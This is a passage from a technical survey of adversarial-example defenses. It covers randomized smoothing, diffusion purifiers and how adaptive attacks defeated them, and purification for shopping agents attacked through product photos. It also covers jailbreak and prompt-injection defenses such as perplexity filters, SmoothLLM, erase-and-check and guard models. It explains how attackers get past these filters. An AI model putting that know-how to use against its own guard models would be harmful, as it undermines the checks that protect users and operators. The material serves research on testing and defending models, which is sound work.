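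In a companion article, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), the same researchers report no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers, apart from one method with a proof. Random preprocessing can hinder a black-box attacker who can make only a few queries, since the system may answer the same query differently each time. But such an attacker may still infer the transformations and simulate them. In 2020, after attacking a defense for audio transcription software, Tramèr and colleagues had similarly advised that randomness rarely helps a defense unless the design has a principled reason for it.

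### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. This limits the advantage a detector seems to get from being able to reject an adversarial picture without working out what it shows.

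A classifier with a detector is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. Requiring a correct label on x itself rules out a detector that rejects everything.

The new classifier receives a picture x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x. It runs the detector on x̂ and returns the label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one the detector accepts and returns that picture's label.

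The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. If the search finds a different picture, x′, that picture must also have the right label. Both x and x′ are within ε/2 of x̂, so they are at most ε apart, and a robust detector never accepts a picture with the wrong label within ε of x. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

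Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever it finds a picture within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. This detector is also slow, and it rejects clean pictures on which the classifier isn't robust.

The theorem can be used to check claims about a detector before anyone designs an attack. Suppose developers claim that their CIFAR-10 detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. If they are right, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must also exist, and they could specify it. The best classifier known to Tramèr had about 79%, so the claim would imply a major advance in classification, which is a reason to doubt it.

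Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied such an advance on at least one image dataset. Xu and colleagues claimed at least 67% robust accuracy for feature squeezing on ImageNet at an l2 distance of 1.0, while the best classifier in the comparison kept 54% at 0.5. Yin and colleagues claimed 90% for their CIFAR-10 detectors at 1.7, compared with 66% for a classifier at half that distance. An attack with a better loss function later broke those detectors. Another detector was claimed to be robust on handwritten digits at 8.9, which is farther than the average digit is from the nearest digit with another label, so an attacker could replace one digit with another. Most of the 14 papers included no tests against adaptive attacks.

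A defender could reply that the implied classifiers are so slow that their high accuracy isn't surprising. Tramèr answered that nobody knew how to turn extra computing time into robustness, whereas there was evidence that robustness depends on the amount of training data. The construction adds a long search for each input but no new data. His answer is a judgment about research in 2021 and isn't part of the proof, so a claim that seems implausible could still be true.

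A claim can pass this check and still be false. Roth and colleagues claimed 66% robust accuracy for their detector at a distance of 8/255, which was plausible because a classifier had already reached 79% at half that distance. An adaptive attack defeated the detector completely in 2020.

The theorem has several limits:

- It doesn't carry over results about computing time. For some artificial tasks, learning a robust classifier is known to take too much computation, but a robust detector could still be practical, because the classifier it implies may be impractically slow. Results about how much training data robustness requires do apply to detectors.
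- It needs a distance for which two steps of ε/2 never lead farther than ε. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not have this property.
- It tells us less about defenses with proofs, since anyone with unlimited time can verify a classifier by checking every picture within the limit. Published results fit the theorem anyway. The best proven classifier in the comparison had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and the best proven detector had 37% at 8/255.

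Attackers of guard wrappers usually have no distance limit, so the theorem does not apply to them. Impossibility results for text filters rest on other arguments.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a kind of random preprocessing that does offer a guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Others had already proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest one possible without further assumptions about the classifier.

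Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x + η, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every color value. Suppose f gives its most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no perturbation with an l2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

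can change g's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

For example, let σ be 0.5, and suppose that f labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda" and the other 10% "truck". Then

R = 0.25 · (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64

The attacker must therefore change the picture by an l2 distance of at least 0.64 before g can answer anything but "panda".

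The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noise. Adding a perturbation δ to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and f can't answer very differently on the two. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier would lose the most votes for "panda" while still giving that answer 90% of the time on the original cloud. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this worst case, the share of "panda" votes after the move is

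Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With a move of 0.3, this is Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%, so "panda" still wins. At 0.64 it falls to 50%, and beyond that "panda" can lose.

The proof covers every possible f, so it holds however the attacker searches and whether or not f has useful gradients. Researchers call the result a certificate. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with R at least that large. It is a lower bound on a defense's robustness, while testing with attacks gives an upper bound.

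The guarantee does not depend on the noise confusing the attacker, so Gao and colleagues' argument does not rule it out, even though smoothing adds noise and then trains the classifier to ignore it. The majority vote in their one-number example is a smoothed classifier. It is no more robust than the original, and the formula gives the input's exact distance from the boundary. Smoothing can do more for a neural network, whose boundaries are much more irregular. Cohen and colleagues certified substantially higher accuracy for a smoothed network than an undefended network of the same design kept under the DeepFool attack.

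### What the guarantee costs

No one can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender has to estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture to get a certificate with at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics processor. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is only about 4σ, because the sample can't show that the probability is exactly 1.

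A prediction without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system gave no answer for 12% of ordinary pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause the same failure by changing a picture until two labels get almost equal shares of the vote. The certificate guarantees that the wrong label does not win within the radius, but the system may still return no answer.

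Smoothing also lowers ordinary accuracy. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. An ordinary network of the same type gets about 76% on ImageNet, compared with these results for smoothed networks:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at a radius of 1.0, and 19% at 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at a radius of 3.0 |

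The guarantee holds only for l2 distance. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. If an attacker changes them all equally, an l2 distance of 0.64 allows a change of only about 0.4/255 in each. The l-infinity limit of 8/255, common in attack studies, allows an l2 distance of about 12, which is far larger than any radius in the table. This is why Gao and colleagues could attack smoothed classifiers at 8/255 without contradicting the theorem. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes by changing the noise, as well as negative results about what smoothing can achieve. A certificate of this kind covers a rotated picture or one with a sticker on it only if the total change is within the radius.

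### Adding a denoiser

The base classifier must recognize pictures under heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. But many users want to protect a classifier they cannot retrain. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by Salman and colleagues, puts a denoising network D in front of such a classifier. The system adds noise to each copy of the picture, removes as much of it as possible with D, classifies the results, and takes a vote across the copies. Salman and colleagues applied this to commercial image-recognition services, which they could only query.

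The certificate remains valid because the theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, which is now the denoiser followed by the original classifier, f(D(x)). Liao and colleagues' denoiser failed in 2018 because an attacker could compute gradients through it. Here the guarantee comes from the noise and the vote, so those gradients don't help an attacker within the radius. A poor denoiser leads to wrong labels, smaller radii or no answer, but it cannot make a certificate false.

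The quality of the denoiser therefore determines how useful the system is. Salman and colleagues nearly matched Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy when they had full access to the classifier, but not when they could only query it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise from pictures. Without retraining the diffusion model or the classifier, they certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5, which was 14 percentage points higher than the best previous result and 30 points higher than the earlier version of denoised smoothing.

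*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) found that denoisers often "hallucinate", producing a clean-looking picture that no longer shows the original object. The classifier's confidence helps identify these pictures, and leaving them out when fine-tuning the classifier raised certified accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that denoising in many steps is slower and lets errors build up. Denoising errors lower certified accuracy but don't invalidate the certificates, whereas a diffusion model that purifies pictures without the noise-and-vote procedure has no certificate.

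## 2021 to 2026: purification with diffusion models

Most diffusion purifiers have no certificate because certification takes too much computation. They clean and classify each image only once. Without a certificate, the only evidence of robustness is that attacks fail, and an attack on a large, slow, randomized model can easily fail because the tester ran it badly.

### DiffPure

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which most later purifiers build on. DiffPure combines an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier and retrains neither. It adds random noise to the picture, removes noise with the diffusion model in many small steps, and passes the result to the classifier. Nie and colleagues expected the added noise to wash out the perturbation and the diffusion model to restore a natural picture.

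The defender sets the amount of noise by choosing a time t* between 0 and 1. If xₐ is the attacked picture and η is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noisy picture is

x(t*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · η

The number α starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as t* grows. It equals e⁻ᴮ, where B is the noise rate added up from time 0 to t*. The rate rises in a straight line, and the usual constants for this kind of diffusion model take it from 0.1 at time 0 to 20 at time 1. For t* = 0.1,

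B = 0.1 × 0.1 + 19.9 × 0.1² / 2 ≈ 0.11

so α is about 0.90. The purifier multiplies the picture by 0.95 and adds noise with a deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models use color values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual one, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. In any single color value, the noise is typically about five times as large as the perturbation.

This comparison overstates how effective the noise is. The attacker coordinates all 3,072 changes to a CIFAR-10 picture, while random noise mostly cancels out. Along the direction of a full-strength perturbation, the perturbation has a length of about 3.3, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32. The noisy picture still contains the perturbation, so the diffusion model has to remove it.

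More noise makes that easier. At t* = 0.3, the same two figures are 2.2 and 0.78. But the picture's contrast drops to 63%, and the noise also hides real details as faint as the perturbation. The diffusion model has to generate replacements for them, and with enough noise it may produce a different object.

Nie and colleagues proved two theorems about this trade-off. The first shows that clean and attacked pictures become statistically more alike as the noise increases, but not how alike they are at a given t*, and an attacker can choose the perturbation after the defender has fixed t*. The second limits the distance between the purified picture and the clean original to the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. This limit is never smaller than the perturbation, so the theorem doesn't show that purification brings a picture closer to the original. Liu and Wei (2025), in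 *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the l2 distance on CIFAR-10 and found that purification increased it from 1.08 to 3.64.

In DiffPure's first evaluation, Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack up to 5.4 percentage points higher than the best adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.7 points higher on ImageNet. Against kinds of perturbation not used in the adversarial training, the advantage reached 36 points.

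### Gradients through hundreds of steps

An adaptive attack needs the gradient of the loss through the whole purifier. Backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues observed that developers of earlier purifiers had either tested only black-box attacks or approximated the gradient. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation that runs the denoising backward and updates the gradient along the way. This method needs little memory, but the gradient is accurate only if the numerical solver's errors are small.

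Checkpointing is more exact. The attacker saves the picture after each denoising step, discards everything else, and recomputes a step's inner results when the backward pass reaches it. This uses less memory but more computation. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) combines checkpointing with PGD and with AutoAttack's improved version of PGD.

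Randomness in the purifier multiplies the computation needed to attack it. If an attack takes 200 steps and averages 20 random draws at each, and the purifier takes 100 denoising steps, attacking one picture requires 400,000 runs of the diffusion network, not counting the backward passes. Testers can save time by using fewer attack steps, fewer draws or a gradient that takes less computation, but each of these weakens the attack and makes the defense look better.

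### Falling figures

Nie and colleagues measured 70.6% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) doubted this figure because the adjoint method depends on the solver and because nobody had compared different attacks that used the full gradient. They recommended PGD with EOT, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Li and colleagues later measured 45.8%. Adversarial training keeps about 66% under PGD, so DiffPure no longer outperformed it.

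Lee and Kim also proposed an improved purifier that adds and removes noise eight times. It kept 55.8% accuracy under their attack. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure, rather than designing a new one for it.

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) tried to make the attack stronger. They attributed AutoAttack's failures to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and randomness. To save memory, they processed the purifier in segments. They also added a second loss at intermediate steps, which rewards the attacker for making the denoising deviate from its normal path. This loss needs enough weight to counter the vanishing gradient, but too much weight makes the attack favor disrupting the denoising over causing a wrong label.

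Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffHammer* that different random purifications of a picture can have different weak points, so the average gradient that EOT uses may not lead to any of them. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to defeat.

They also criticized the scoring, because most testers purified the final adversarial picture only once and recorded whether the classifier was wrong. If the classifier mislabels 20% of a picture's possible purifications, a single trial will usually count that picture as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters less for a login system, which can block someone after a few attempts, than for a spam filter, which usually lets the sender try again.

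In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in all the earlier implementations of checkpointing for diffusion purifiers. One was that rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some purifiers also repeatedly steer the denoising toward the original input, so the input influences the result in a second way, which the earlier code left out of the gradient. Standard attack software purified the random draws one at a time, so testers had used too few.

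Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors and averaged up to 128 draws per step on CIFAR-10. Even when they scored only one purification, plain AutoAttack then did much better than earlier attacks. The special techniques from *DiffAttack* and *DiffHammer* made attacks weaker. When Kassis and colleagues also counted repeated submissions, robust accuracy fell below 17.2%.

They then tried a stronger defense, which purifies several copies of the picture and takes a majority vote on the label. For the picture with a 20% error rate, a vote over 11 copies gives the right label about 99% of the time. Voting preserved some robustness against attacks with the usual limits. To defeat voting, they adapted an attack on image watermarks that makes smooth perturbations by changing neighboring pixels together. This reduced accuracy to about 0%. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because,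 as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this attack limited an estimate of how different the picture looks, not the change to each color value.

Kassis and colleagues also explained why purification fails. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, so a gradient attack on the whole system can steer it into producing pictures that the classifier mislabels. Developers had treated it as a fixed filter that returns any input to the region of natural pictures. Gu and Rigazio had found in 2014 that denoising autoencoders could be attacked the same way.

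### Robustness with the noise held fixed

An attack on a random purifier can fail because few adversarial examples exist or because the noise keeps the attacker from finding them. Liu and Wei separated the two effects by fixing the purifier's random numbers during the attack and the test. DiffPure kept 16.8% accuracy in a test of this kind by Yiming Liu and colleagues, which Liu and Wei cite. An undefended network normally keeps almost none, so purification seems to offer some protection that doesn't depend on hiding the noise.

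Liu and Wei traced this protection to compression. They took slightly altered copies of one picture and purified them all with the same noise. The copies' average l2 distance from their center fell from 1.00 to 0.24. Purifiers that compressed pictures more were also more robust in the fixed-noise test. When Liu and Wei varied the noise as well, the distance after purification grew to 3.28. The noise affected the output about 170 times as much as the changes to the input did.

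The 16.8% figure assumes more knowledge than a real attacker would have. A defender can draw new random numbers for each input, and this kind of secret meets the two conditions Carlini and colleagues set in 2019. DiffPure's accuracy against the best attack on unknown noise could therefore be higher than 16.8%, though no higher than the 46% already measured. Liu and Wei found that EOT does not make up for the attacker not knowing the noise, because the average gradient can differ greatly from the best direction for the noise the defender draws.

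Some developers add more randomness. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) varied how much of the noise a purifier replaced at each denoising step. Robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily with the share of new noise, so they replaced all of it. Accuracy would also rise if the extra randomness only made the gradient noisier, and their experiment can't distinguish this from real robustness. Their purifier also steers its output toward the input, and Kassis and colleagues found that earlier code computed incomplete gradients for purifiers that do this.

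### AutoAttack and BPDA on diffusion purifiers

In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) claim a new record for robustness on ImageNet. Their comparison with earlier purifiers also shows how much the choice of attack matters. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, including results for a 2021 purifier by Yoon and colleagues that used a model related to diffusion models.

| Defense | Accuracy under BPDA with EOT | Under AutoAttack | Under PGD with EOT |
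|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 67% | 60% | 33% |
| DiffPure | 81% | 63% | 47% |
| Lee and Kim | 82% (one cycle of noise) | 70% (eight cycles) | 56% (eight cycles) |
| NADD | 85% | 71% | 60% |
| Adversarial training | not given | 63% | 66% |

AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD, so it should reduce accuracy more than PGD alone. It does for the adversarially trained network, but every purifier's accuracy is at least 11 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. This is probably because AutoAttack, as these testers ran it, handles the purifiers' randomness poorly.

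NADD adds much more noise than DiffPure, then keeps the image from changing too much by pulling it toward a random point near the input during the early denoising steps. The point must be far enough from the input that the purifier doesn't copy the perturbation, but close enough to preserve the object. When Nguyen and colleagues continued the pull until the end of denoising, robust accuracy was close to zero because the purifier had restored the perturbation.

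Nguyen and colleagues tested NADD more carefully than many developers had tested earlier purifiers. It needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so they could compute full gradients, and their PGD attack on CIFAR-10 took 200 steps with 20 draws per step. But their ImageNet record of 44.2% at a limit of 4/255 comes from AutoAttack, which the CIFAR-10 results suggest is too weak. They expected the extra noise to help by "deceiving white-box attacks", which would make it a form of gradient masking. They left attacks designed for NADD to future work. The best settings also differed between l-infinity and l2 attacks, and a defender can't know which to expect.

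BPDA does even worse than AutoAttack against the purifiers, leaving accuracy 26 to 35 points higher than PGD does. Hanrui Wang and colleagues explain that BPDA's simplest form treats the purifier as the identity function, which a diffusion purifier does not resemble. Liu and Wei found that the purifier moves a picture three times as far as the attacker did, and that with fixed noise it removes most small changes but preserves those that lead to other natural-looking pictures. An attacker should concentrate on the changes that survive, but the identity function passes all changes equally, so it can't be used to identify them.

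Developers still use this form of BPDA. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports better robustness than earlier purifiers, and its white-box tests use BPDA with the identity function, at up to 200 steps. Running more steps reduces random error but does not correct a misleading gradient. The results may be correct, but this test provides little support for them.

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) unintentionally showed how fragile some adversarial test pictures are. They converted pictures made with AutoAttack to ordinary image files, which rounds each color value to a whole number from 0 to 255. This alone restored accuracy to 38%, and their blurring filter raised it to 56%. A developer who tests a purifier on unrounded pictures will credit it with repairs that saving the file would have made.

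### Realistic compression

JPEG discards detail and leaves visible artifacts, whereas some newer compression programs use neural networks to fill in the detail they discard. A realistic decoder invents a plausible texture for a tree's leaves rather than reproducing the exact one. Räber and colleagues suspected that this would also remove perturbations, since invented detail doesn't have to come from the attacker's picture.

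*Keep It Real* revisited an earlier paper by the same researchers, which had argued that compression itself made classifiers more robust. They found shortcomings in the earlier tests and reran them with stronger attacks. Besides white-box PGD, they used BPDA with the identity function and with a network trained to imitate the compression. They also tried to distort the decoder's output as much as possible, and for models with adjustable realism, they computed gradients at a different setting from the one the defender used.

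Greater realism clearly improved robustness on ImageNet. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, CRDR, a model with adjustable realism, kept 16% accuracy at its low-realism setting and 35% at its high one. At 16/255, it kept 4% and 8%. JPEG kept 5% at the smaller limit and almost nothing at the larger one. MRIC, another realistic model, had the best result at 4/255, with 39%, though Räber and colleagues tested it only with PGD.

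They concluded that gradient masking did not explain the difference. The compression models are differentiable and deterministic, which rules out two common causes of obfuscated gradients. Accuracy also falls steadily as the limit grows, as it should. But most of the attacks took only 10 PGD steps, the same number that had made *Ensemble Diversity* look strong. Realistic compression is therefore probably harder to attack than JPEG, though the figures may be too high. Even if they are correct, 39% is no better than adversarial training, which kept 39% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at the same limit in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison.

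### One attack against many purifiers

Hanrui Wang and colleagues tested whether it helps a defender to keep the choice of purifier secret or switch between several at random. They attacked a fast purifier called DDIM together with a classifier, then put eight other purifiers in front of the same classifier and submitted the altered pictures again. The eight included a simple averaging filter, JPEG, DiffPure and four later diffusion purifiers. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, without any queries to the new systems.

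The shared classifier made this easier, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because attacks computed through a weak purifier transferred poorly to the diffusion purifiers. Hanrui Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers with the same goal preserve similar changes, so an attacker with a good public purifier may not need to know which one the defender uses. Warren He and colleagues had found a similar overlap between detectors in 2017.

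### Web pages read by AI agents

A purifier could be useful for AI agents that browse the web, because they look at pictures supplied by strangers. In November 2026, Lin, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* with an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads both pictures and text. The agent saw a shop page with five products and had to pick the one requested. The attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, enough to be visible but not to hide what the photo showed. With no defense, these attacks made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages.

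Lin and colleagues first computed perturbations without accounting for the defense. They then ran a "same-page" adaptive attack, which takes 60 further steps through the defense on the page used for testing. They used BPDA for JPEG and exact gradients for the diffusion purifiers, averaging two noise draws at each step. The table shows how often the agent still picked the right product.

| Defense | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware of defense | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
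|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise only | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier, fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Divide-and-Conquer is a diffusion purifier that adds more noise to the parts of the page that the agent's model attends to most. Lin and colleagues shortened it from 200 denoising steps to four. This cut the time to purify a shop page once from 46 seconds to one second, with little effect on accuracy against attackers unaware of the defense. They also tested two other diffusion purifiers on 20 pages. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy from 45% to 30% for one and from 25% to 10% for the other.

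The amount of noise mattered more than where the purifier added it. Removing Divide-and-Conquer's attention mask made little difference. With a fixed noise level, accuracy against attackers unaware of the purifier rose from 52% at a level of 0.1 to 85% at 0.2. At 0.4 it fell slightly to 82%, and the purifier lowered accuracy on clean pages by 15.5 points. Another purifier, SSNI, estimates how much noise each input needs, but its estimates for an attacked photo and a clean one were almost the same because smooth perturbations looked like normal picture content.

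Purifiers can also erase what the agent needs to read. Many shrink images to 256 × 256 pixels, the input size of their diffusion model. On questions about text in photographs, this lowered Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy by 36 points. Cleaning the picture in overlapping tiles at its original size lowered it by only 4.

A separate test on those photographs, with perturbations limited to 8/255, shows how easily a fixed set of attacks can overstate a defense's robustness. Lin and colleagues prepared perturbations to survive JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95, and JPEG at quality 20 kept 67% accuracy against them. When they added an attack prepared for qualities down to 10, accuracy fell to 57%. Part of JPEG's apparent robustness had come from a quality setting the attacker had not prepared for.

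The diffusion purifiers' advantage over JPEG on the shop pages is large, but Lin and colleagues describe their adaptive results as upper bounds on robust accuracy. When they extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy fell from 95% to 80% with the fixed noise level and from 97.5% to 95% with Divide-and-Conquer. They also varied the perturbation limit on 10 pages. Tripling it from 8/255 to 24/255 should have made the attack clearly more successful, but accuracy went from 70% to 75% with Divide-and-Conquer and from 80% to 75% with the fixed noise level. Ten pages are too few to rule out chance, but the lack of a clear gain from a larger limit is one of the five warning signs from 2018, and it suggests that a better attack would lower the purifiers' accuracy further.

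## 2023 to 2026: text filters and open guard models under adaptive attack

Researchers also tried cleaning or screening inputs to language models. Attackers usually attempt either a jailbreak, in which users try to get answers that the model should refuse, or a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for another person.

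Many early text defenses were responses to GCG, an automatic attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG computes strings that make a model more likely to comply with a forbidden request. The strings usually look like gibberish, and they often stop working if a few characters change. Defenders could therefore try to detect or damage the gibberish, much as image defenses tried to detect or remove faint static.

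### Perplexity, paraphrasing and retokenization

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Neel Jain and colleagues, tested several simple defenses on small open models such as Vicuna-7B.

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. The model reads the prompt one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each token a probability p based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens,

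perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish has far higher perplexity than normal writing, so a threshold can separate the two. PixelDefend (2017) also relied on the assumption that adversarial inputs look improbable to a generative model. That assumption holds for GCG's strings, but *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that perplexity filters do worse against other attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that attackers who know about the filter can use fluent text.

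Paraphrasing applies the idea of image purification to text. A second language model rewrites the prompt, and the protected model receives only the new version. Rewriting may remove gibberish that an attacker added, but it may also change what the user asked for. An attacker can try to influence what the second model writes, just as attackers of image purifiers steered the generative model, so the second model needs protection too.

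Retokenization keeps the text but splits some tokens into smaller pieces, so "studying" might reach the model as "stud" and "ying". Neel Jain and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial strings depend on particular combinations of tokens. Ordinary text should survive the splitting, because training data contains many misspellings and broken words. The closest image defense is Xie and colleagues' random resizing, which also changed the input's form while leaving its content recognizable.

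Neel Jain and colleagues compared attack success with and without these defenses and considered attackers who knew about them. They concluded that adaptive attacks were harder on text than on images because existing search methods were weak and needed a lot of computation. This gave reason to expect better attacks later and made the defenses' early results hard to interpret.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey et al., 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to text. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and sends every copy to the language model. A separate judge labels each reply as harmful or not, and the system returns one of the replies with the majority label.

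They started from the observation that GCG's strings are fragile. Inserting random characters or replacing a continuous stretch cut attack success below 1% when they changed 10% of a string's characters. Scattered replacements were less effective at that rate. The strings were a fixed set computed for the harmful requests in the AdvBench collection.

As with image purifiers, the vote makes the more common outcome more certain. An attack that works on 20% of altered copies will rarely win a majority, but one that works on 80% almost always will. SmoothLLM therefore works against fragile attacks but not against those that usually survive the alterations. A request in ordinary sentences often stays readable with a few wrong letters, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the protection against such attacks as moderate. The paper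 also finds that altering characters makes the model worse at normal tasks, and it proposes changes that preserve meaning instead.

Cohen and colleagues' certificate does not carry over to SmoothLLM because their proof concerns Gaussian noise and l2 distance, which do not apply to strings of characters. Robey and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks of their own, and *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM resisted them to some extent. Few developers of image defenses had run such tests in 2017. Nearly all had begun to by 2020, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen image defenses that year, so resistance to a developer's own attacks is limited evidence of robustness.

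### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a text defense that does come with a guarantee. It deletes parts of a prompt, runs a safety filter on the original and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. Erase-and-check runs a filter on the prompt with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens removed from the end. One of those versions is the original request. If the filter flags that version, erase-and-check flags the whole prompt, whatever the attacker added. So if the filter catches 90% of plain harmful requests, erase-and-check catches at least 90% of the same requests with any addition of up to 20 tokens.

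As in smoothing, the proof covers every possible search by the attacker, but here distance is measured by the number of added tokens. Kumar and colleagues considered three threat models, in which the attacker adds tokens at the end of the prompt, as a block anywhere in it, or scattered throughout it. The number of checks grows quickly as the attacker gets more choice over where to add tokens. For a 100-token prompt, the defense needs 21 checks to cover additions of up to 20 tokens at the end, and 1,811 if that block can be anywhere. If the tokens can be scattered, covering even three of them takes 166,751 checks.

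More checks also mean more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would reject about 2% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 84% after 1,811. These numbers exaggerate the effect because errors on similar texts are not independent, but Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy on safe prompts fell as they erased more. They named running time as the main limitation. The guarantee also covers only additions, so it does not hold when an attacker rewords the request that the filter was supposed to recognize.

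### How developers train and place a guard model

An open guard model is usually an existing language model trained further as a classifier. Its developers define categories of harm, label a collection of prompts and replies, and train the model to predict the labels. The model then outputs a probability that a text is unsafe, which the operator compares with a threshold. Some guard models, including the first Llama Guard, write out a verdict instead. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes models that let the operator change the list of harm categories. The operator can place a guard before the main model, after it, or both.

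Open guard models vary widely in size. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has a version with 86 million parameters, and its Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed guard models on one GPU and measured about 15 milliseconds per input for that version of Prompt Guard 2 and 86 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4. WildGuard, an open model with 7 billion parameters, took 553 milliseconds.

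Prompt injection detectors are often small text classifiers fine-tuned on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. They learn what past attacks looked like, so they may miss a new attack that looks different. Derya and Sunar add that these classifiers judge only the text, while the effect of an adversarial string depends on the model behind the guard. A string can therefore be meaningless to the guard and still change the model's behavior.

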